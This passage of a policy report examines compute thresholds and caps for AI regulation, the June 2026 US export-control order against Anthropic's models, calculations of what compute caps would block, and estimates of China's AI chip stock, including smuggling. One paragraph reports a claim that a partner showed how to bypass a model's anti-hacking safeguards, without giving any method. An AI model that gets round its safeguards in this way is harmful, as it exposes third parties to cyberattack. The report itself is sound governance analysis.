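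Critics reply that compute is a poor measure of danger. *Beyond Training* cites the researcher Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Algorithms are also improving, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, in about two and a half years a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

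Supporters disagree about whether the limit should rise or fall over time. Belfield describes a threshold that rises to cover only the few largest systems. Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to revise the limit as developers reach the same performance with less compute, which implies lowering it. The choice depends on whether the purpose is to supervise the leading developers or to prevent anyone from obtaining a particular ability. An error in the number also does more harm under a cap, because a cap set too low blocks harmless models, whereas a threshold set too low burdens them with extra testing and paperwork.

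### The withdrawals of June 2026

The United States has had no federal training threshold since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would share advanced models with the government before release. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

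Ten days later the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, an American AI developer, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

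The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

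On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6 on the same day as the partial exemption. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the model to "a small group of trusted partners". The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. On 8 July, news came that the government had approved a general launch.

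### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm says that using the second rule to impose a worldwide licence requirement is unprecedented, because the rule names specific countries such as China and Russia.

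The letter also treated access to a model over a network as an export. This contradicted BIS's long-standing position on remote access and went further than its later rule on rented chips.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have wanted to control. Export law best fits the first, a model's weights, which are the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users. The second is dangerous outputs, such as working code for a cyberattack. An essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that these outputs do not exist until someone asks for them, and that BIS itself has said that potential access is not a release. Controlling the third, all access, would cover every foreign user but has the weakest basis in past practice. An Anthropic customer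 with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

### Licensing in practice

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner argues this more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, and Conner argues that a request made in those circumstances is voluntary in name only. The criticism crosses party lines. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, describes the Anthropic letter as the mandatory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed.

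The word "licensing" should be used with caution. OpenAI described the restriction as a short-term step, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no basis in statute. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. For GPT-5.6, however, the process did work like a licence, because officials decided who could use the model and when the public could have it. Whether the same applies to later models depends largely on the voluntary framework, which the administration reportedly finished in early August and did not publish. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

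### How an order on one model differs from a limit on compute

The letter to Anthropic did not reduce anyone's computing power. Anthropic kept its chips, and its other models stayed online, so it could use the same hardware to serve those models or train new ones. A chip control works more slowly but affects every model the buyer might have trained or run.

An order on a model can stop inference directly, which none of the training thresholds does. It can take effect within hours and is easy to reverse. But developers cannot plan for it as they can for a compute threshold. An engineer can estimate months ahead whether a run will exceed 10^26 FLOP, but cannot know whether someone will find a way around the finished model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June order for this reason, describing it as an arbitrary decision made after release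 and without agreed thresholds.

Customers who lose one model can also switch to a competitor's the same day, while moving a large training run to other chips takes much longer. If Anthropic is right that other public models could find the same flaws, removing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers.

The order worked only because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The White House framework does not cover such open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3, according to Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Limits on chips can still restrict the computing power that developers of those models have for training the next version.

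## Calculations of what a compute cap would do

No law now in force caps the size of a training run, so the evidence on what a cap would do comes from calculations. Researchers estimate how much computing power AI research, training or misuse has needed, then work out what a limit would have blocked.

### A cap on research

Developers improve their models by using more compute and by finding more efficient methods. A cap directly limits the compute they can use, but its effect on the discovery of new methods depends on how much compute that research needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) contains the first estimate of this amount from data. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the treaty banning runs above 10^24 FLOP.

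Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or in the earlier models they were built on. Each had to be in actual use, regardless of how often researchers had cited it. The list ranges from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, to ways of splitting a training run across thousands of chips. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations used to train all the models in the original paper, including comparison runs, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware where possible.

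Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing a mathematically identical calculation, so the researchers did not have to train a whole model to check the result. Several still needed hundreds of chips for a short test.

Barnett then modelled two kinds of cap, one on the total operations a researcher or company may use in a given period and one on the speed of the hardware it may own. An innovation stays within reach if the original work used less than the cap. About half stay within reach if the cap equals the compute that trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and about half if it equals eight H100s. Barnett's appendix lists the figures for every innovation, which allows a count at other levels:

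| Cap on total operations (FLOP) | Innovations within reach | Share of the 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 14 | 39% |
| 10^21 | 18 | 50% |
| 10^22 | 24 | 67% |
| 10^23 | 29 | 81% |
| 10^24 | 36 | 100% |

The innovation that used the most computing power took 3.9 × 10^23 operations across all its experiments. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 operations for a single run would therefore have blocked none of the innovations.

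Barnett had less data on hardware, with figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of these, 14 needed no more than eight H100s and 20 no more than 100. The 13 without figures include ten of the 12 innovations that took more than 10^22 operations, so the hardware count omits most of the innovations that used the most compute. Barnett also tested the two caps separately. Together, a limit of 10^21 operations and one of eight H100s would allow at most 12 of the 36 innovations. But most of the innovations that the hardware cap would block are methods for training on many chips, which are of little use to anyone allowed only eight.

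Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. By the same reasoning, American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

Only very tight caps might have a large effect, and the level that counts as tight is rising. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow progress, although they are a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train the leading models of 2025. The projection assumes that researchers need the compute they use. In Barnett's data, researchers with more hardware also used more operations, so part of the growth may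 have occurred only because richer laboratories run bigger experiments.

Other assumptions make caps look weaker than they would be. Barnett counted published successes, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at full scale. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cites an OpenAI researcher who said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A laboratory under a cap could not find out which ones fail. Barnett's catalogue also leaves out post-training, where developers have been spending more and more compute on reinforcement learning. However, caps could also be weaker than they look, because researchers can spread their computing over a longer time. One of Barnett's examples is a budget of 10^21 operations a month, which adds up to 1.2 × 10^22 in a year and would cover 25 of the 36 innovations.

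The count also treats all innovations as equally valuable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the Transformer and the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. The Transformer was among the discoveries in Barnett's catalogue that took the least compute, and one H100 at 40 per cent of its peak could repeat all the original experiments in about 28 hours. But its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that it needed 7.9 times less compute than the design it replaced to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Under a cap of 10^21 operations, researchers could still have invented the Transformer, but they would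 have missed most of its benefit.

### The erosion of a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold weakens as better methods lower the compute that a given ability needs. If an ability takes C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it takes:

C / g^t

If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years, or about 2.1 years when g = 3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the same calculation in chips: a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Hardware improvements also increase computing per dollar by a factor of about 1.3 each year, so the cost of reaching the ability falls 3.9-fold a year, and tenfold in 1.7 years.

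The value of 3 is based on language models released between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates vary widely. The most recent, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), is about 2.5. It is a weighted average that gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models, so it is an imperfect fit for a training threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a main estimate of 6. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured rates of 16 to 60 in models from 2023 to 2025, and its author expects 20, with an interval from 2 to 200.

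| Source | g per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Need after three years, starting from 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 2.5 years | 6 × 10^23 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify* | 3 | 2.1 years | 4 × 10^23 |
| *A Rosetta Stone* | 6 | 1.3 years | 5 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1 year | 10^22 |
| MIRI | 20 | 9 months | 10^21 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's estimate measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given ability falls after one developer has reached it. That is the relevant rate for a threshold, since a regulator wants to know when other developers can reach a dangerous ability with less compute than the threshold. The measurement is noisy. For each level of ability, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute, and the estimated reductions ranged from a factor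 of 2 to a factor of about 30,000 a year. A critic suggested in the paper's discussion that two unusually inefficient models were driving the result. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16.

Such rates cannot be projected far. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 5 × 10^19 in three years, about as much as the original Transformer experiments. Developers also often catch up by training smaller models on a larger model's output. Epoch AI points out that this method does not produce abilities beyond those of the larger model. If a cap prevented anyone from training the larger model, that output would not exist, and g would probably be lower than in the recent data.

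Even the lower estimates are a problem for a cap with a small exemption. MIRI's draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40 per cent of peak speed, such a group performs about 2 × 10^23 operations a year. An ability that takes 10^25 operations today would come within its reach after 3.6 years if g is 3, and after 1.7 years if g is 10. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap and inspecting smaller machines. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research. Limits on research would be harder to verify than limits on chips, and harder still once AI systems can do the research themselves.

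### Harmful uses that need little compute

Some harmful uses already require far less compute than any threshold. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated the compute needed for four kinds of campaign using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters: a phishing attack on a company of about 1,000 employees, a network of fake accounts posting about Brexit, telephone fraud with cloned voices, and the mass production of fake nude images.

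Puri took the scale of each campaign from a documented case. The Brexit network, for example, posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks, so Puri's simulation used 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each. Puri measured the operations and memory traffic of open text, image and speech models on a V100, an older Nvidia chip, and multiplied them by the number of items in the campaign. Puri varied the inputs at random, then widened the range of results tenfold in both directions to allow for steps and savings that the simulation did not include.

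Most of the resulting ranges fit within the capacity of one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign, and a buyer could get them second-hand for a few thousand dollars.

Could a regulator simply set the limit lower? To answer this, Puri estimated the compute for five ordinary academic and business workloads. The first row below is a separate calculation for the Brexit network, using the rule of two operations per parameter per token:

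| Workload | Operations (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Brexit network: writing all the posts | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Transcribing calls in a 20-seat call centre for 8 hours | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening email for phishing in a firm of 1,000 for 8 hours | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects from a self-driving car for 4 hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
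| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 |

These figures do not support Puri's claim that all the ordinary workloads need more compute than all the harmful campaigns. Only the advertising system clearly needs more than the Brexit network. The figures for the car and the proteins overlap with the network's, and those for the call centre and the email filter are lower. The filter's figure is also too low because of an arithmetic error. Puri assumes 1,000 employees with 100 emails each, at 100 tokens per email, which makes 10 million tokens, but uses 800,000 in the calculation. The corrected figure is about 10^16, the same as the bottom of the Brexit range.

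The policy conclusion still holds after the correction, because overlap alone makes a low limit unworkable. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak would reach a limit of 10^16 operations in about 25 seconds. That limit would stop every version of the Brexit campaign except the smallest, but it would also stop the protein research, the advertising system's training and nearly all of the self-driving car's object recognition.

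The estimates also depend on small models being good enough to deceive people, which Puri concedes is not fully proven. As partial support, Puri cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. A bigger gap is that compute was not the scarce input in the original cases. The phishing attack took place in 2015, and the Brexit network also predates modern language models. Attackers needed access to company email accounts, which the simulation assumes they already have, and thousands of social media accounts. Puri's calculation shows that a compute limit could do little to prevent such campaigns, but it does not show how many more of them cheap models will cause.

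### Experiments and mass deployment

A cap can still restrict developers when a single training run or campaign needs little compute, because they also use compute for experiments and for serving customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI laboratories often devote a large part of their compute to experiments. If progress depends on those experiments, a cap would also slow the fall in compute requirements, so g would not stay constant.

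Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this case with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate, so halving the growth rate of E eventually halves that of A. If a cap holds E constant, efficiency still improves, but its growth rate falls towards zero. The formula C/g^t with a fixed g would then overstate the erosion.

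Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which show compute growing more slowly from about 2028. They project that AI systems will be able to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that compute limits research and that neither human nor AI researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Their evidence, from two families of open models, supports a link between training compute and ability but does not test the assumption about research.

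That assumption is hard to settle with existing data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used figures from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can replace compute. The result depends on how compute is measured. If it is measured as all research compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution is about 2.6, so more or better researchers can largely make up for missing chips. If it is measured as experiments at the scale of the largest current models, the estimate is close to zero, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips.

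Tadepalli's model goes further in the first direction by letting AI systems do a growing share of the research. With the stock of chips and human researchers held fixed, progress still accelerates without limit in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which are almost the entire subject of Whitfill and colleagues' model, so its results cannot be used to rebut theirs.

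Companies' spending suggests that compute remains valuable to them despite the efficiency gains. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. The total does not separate spending on experiments from spending on serving customers.

Barnett (2026) notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. Serving a billion people 10,000 tokens a day each from a model with 100 billion parameters, however, would take about 230,000 H100s working at 10 per cent of their peak. A hardware cap could prevent deployment on that scale while leaving a small group free to run the same model for itself. Puri accepts that compute limits would help against threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance and swarms of automated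 drones.

### Behaviour under a cap

All these estimates use data from years in which the leading laboratories could buy more compute whenever they had the money. Barnett expects researchers under a cap to run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas earlier and look for methods that suit small models. Each of these changes would reduce the cap's effect, but the catalogue of past innovations doesn't show by how much. The efficiency gains of Chinese developers under export controls are closer to a direct test.

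Barnett (2026) warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect, in which case announcing a cap would increase the amount of hardware that inspectors later have to find.

Companies under a hardware cap would also have to decide how to divide their remaining chips between research and customers. Most AI compute goes to running models, so a developer that lost a third of its chips could protect its research by serving fewer customers, but it would lose some of the revenue that pays for that research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of the research budget, and their equation does not include customers.

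## Counts of chips and computing capacity in China

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, so China is the main place to measure the effects of a compute limit. Nobody publishes a direct count of the chips there. Chinese companies rarely disclose how many they own, smugglers hide theirs, and cloud companies do not disclose what their Chinese customers rent. Analysts therefore work from sales estimates, court papers, customs records and satellite images.

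Estimates of China's computing capacity are usually given in H100 equivalents (H100e), a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 0.76 H100e, and Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.5. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, uses this unit but cautions that speed alone does not fully describe a chip. Like TPP, H100e leaves out memory.

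ChinaTalk's analyst added up chip shipments, reports of smuggling, domestic production and estimated use of Western clouds, and got about 2.7 million H100e. A colleague estimated how much computing China's AI workloads would need and got 2.8 million. The two did not compare numbers until both had finished. The colleague, whose estimate ChinaTalk also published, calls it the less precise of the two and warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

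Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

### Lawful imports

The best-documented lawful purchases are of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American ban of April 2025. These nearly 1.5 million chips equal only about 220,000 H100e, because an H100 has over six times the processing power of an H20.

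Imports of the H200 could have added far more computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Beijing approved a first batch in January 2026, but this did not guarantee delivery, and in November Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the chip to China, as ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported.

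### Diverted chips

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of all the computing power in China, and the upper end would be more than half.

The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from public allegations that chips left lawful supply chains, which add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of a tenth to four-fifths. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

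The other calculation starts from the Chinese black market. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It used a wider range of sellers for 2025, then added an allowance for buyers who smuggle chips without a dealer. This calculation gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two calculations, giving more weight to the one based on allegations.

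Two of the allegations make up almost 90% of the 300,000, and the courts have not yet ruled on most of the cases. The detection rate comes from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud and may not apply to chip smuggling. Averaging the two calculations narrows the interval, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The narrower interval would be justified if the errors in the two calculations were independent, but both rely partly on the same press investigations.

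Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. For all of 2024, it estimated about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's total through 2025 was 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models.

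In a separate check using customs records, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip supply chain, use similar data for 2026 in *No Red Flags*. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

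Nanos and colleagues note that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. They explain that much of this gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. Prices are stronger evidence of smuggling. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, too much for ordinary machines. The researchers estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight B200s, that would buy about 220,000 chips, equivalent to 550,000 H100s, slightly more than the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates for all smuggling in 2025. The calculation assumes that every server in the total held restricted chips.

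### Chips made in China

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates of sales through the end of March 2026, which are 907,000 of the 910C and 600,000 of the older 910B. The 910Cs alone amount to about 690,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

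Nvidia makes more chips than Huawei, and each is faster. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP) forecasts an even wider gap between the countries. According to the Hudson Institute, the IFP expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or about 1 to 2 per cent of American production.

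American export controls limit Huawei's output through its suppliers. SMIC has to make the chips with older manufacturing processes, and many come out defective. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory is at least as serious. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would give it about 100 times Huawei's total computing output. Even if Huawei could smuggle in ten times as much memory as China makes, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

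In September 2026 Huawei postponed overseas sales of its AI chips because it could not meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). A lack of customers therefore does not limit its production.

### Rented computing

Estimates of rented computing are the least certain. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to nine million H100e, and its main conclusion is that nobody knows the true figure. The main American cloud companies own roughly 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022, and the post estimates how much of that could be left for Chinese customers after American AI laboratories have rented their share.

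*Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report from ServerNews that relays the South China Morning Post, estimates only Chinese companies' remote access, at about one million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. An October 2026 IFP study, cited by ABC News, forecasts that rented chips will supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Both forecasts predate the November rule on remote access.

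Chinese companies use the rented chips for their most demanding work, so a count of the chips understates their importance. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They could have rented chips in the United States, but Carnegie suspects they preferred other countries because the US government can more easily gather intelligence within its own borders.

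| How Chinese companies get the chips | Estimate (H100e) | Range | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful H20 imports | 220,000 | None given | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Smuggling | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Total to end of 2025 |
| Huawei's Ascend 910C | 690,000 | None given | Total to March 2026 |
| Renting abroad | 1 million | 670,000 to 9 million | 2026 |

Adding these rows together would not give a total, because they cover different periods and leave out Nvidia chips bought before the H20, older Ascends and chips from smaller Chinese makers. The table does show that smuggling and renting, the two routes around the controls, are each at least comparable in size to the supply from Huawei's main chip.

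### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Cottier and Bye, who work at Epoch AI, bought high-resolution satellite images of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They identified the cooling equipment on and around each building. The type, size and number of the units indicate how much heat they can remove, and so how much power the computers inside can use. Some buildings had too few cooling units for AI chips. The other four had a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.

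They then checked which of the four were running. Water vapour rose from a cooling tower at one building, and turning fans left coloured streaks in the images of others. Three of them were in operation by August 2026. To work out which chips were inside, Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales over time and assumed four months between sale and installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

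That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the top of the interval, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Colossus 2 has over 1.1 million H100e, equal to about two-fifths of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the computing capacity that Chinese companies own or rent.

The site grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 104,000 in December 2026, when the fourth building should open, and 141,000 in early 2028. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed this site. China has plenty of electricity for such projects, so the supply of good chips is more likely to limit their size. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the controls from the effect of Huawei choosing to spread its chips over several campuses.

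### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

The trade press reports that Nvidia held about 95 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2022 and 55 per cent in 2025, when Chinese makers held 41 per cent, but it does so without providing the underlying market data. Tom's Hardware cites two analyst firms, Bernstein and TrendForce. Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at 66 per cent in 2024 and expected it to fall to roughly 8 per cent in the coming years. TrendForce predicted that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60 per cent in 2026 and that domestic suppliers would take about half of it. If so, domestic suppliers' sales in 2026 would equal about 80 per cent of all suppliers' sales in China in 2025.

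Nvidia's annual report for its 2026 financial year describes the company as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. In its forecasts, Nvidia assumes no revenue from selling data-centre chips there.

These shares leave out smuggled chips and most of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A company that stops buying H20s for use in Shanghai and rents B200s in Malaysia lowers Nvidia's share of the Chinese market while using more Nvidia computing power. A fall in Nvidia's share is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers no longer depend on Nvidia, though it is good evidence that Huawei has gained customers.

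### The gap between the models

If the controls work as intended, the shortage of chips should eventually show in the quality of Chinese models. Recent figures for the gap are informed judgements by people who follow the field, not benchmark results:

- In October 2026, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the lead of the best American models at three to six months. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays this from The Information, a technology news site.
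- Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, gives six to nine months and says the United States has about seven times as much compute.
- Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, describes Chinese models as behind by "several months or more".

These gaps look small for a sevenfold difference in computing power. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute would reach that ability about 21 months later. The delay would be about ten months if the requirement fell tenfold a year, and would shrink to eight only at around twentyfold. But national totals are a poor guide to any one project, and a Chinese company can put a large share of its chips into one training run.

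Chinese developers also save compute by training their models on the output of American ones, a form of distillation. The DeepSeek researchers expected the gap to widen to nine months if American companies blocked this completely, so the present gap depends on more than access to chips. OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026, two months before the remote-access rule. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

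Chinese companies report shortages. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, but was still assessing the consequences. Moonshot AI got most of its access to Nvidia chips through foreign data centres and relied on them to train its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh.

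The cancelled deal is better evidence than an executive's warning on an earnings call, because it shows a company giving up computing power it had planned to use. The warning is a claim rather than a measurement, and executives have reasons to blame American rules for delays.

### DeepSeek and the two readings of the controls

DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023 because it exchanged data more slowly. Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the American App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. R1 persuaded many people that the controls had failed, but its success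 showed what a capable company could do with chips that the first rule allowed, and gave little indication of how DeepSeek would do without Nvidia.

In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This was the clearest sign of progress with Chinese hardware, but serving live traffic is inference, which is easier to move to new hardware than training. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expected developers to keep training on Western chips when they could get them. Training on Chinese chips is harder but possible. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*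 examines that claim.

Supporters of the controls read this record as evidence that the controls are delaying China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that they have substantially slowed China's progress, even though American officials repeatedly closed gaps in them too late. RAND's explanation for the strong Chinese models is that a country short of chips can still gather enough to train one leading model, but will have fewer left for experiments, rival companies and serving customers.

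The opposing view is that scarcity has made Chinese companies more efficient and created a market for Chinese chips. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, argues that the controls bought time but also encouraged an independent industry. The growth of Huawei's sales fits this argument. The evidence on efficiency is weaker, because American developers have also become much more efficient without a shortage of chips. Chinese companies may have worked harder on efficiency, but no one can know how efficient they would have become with plentiful H100s.

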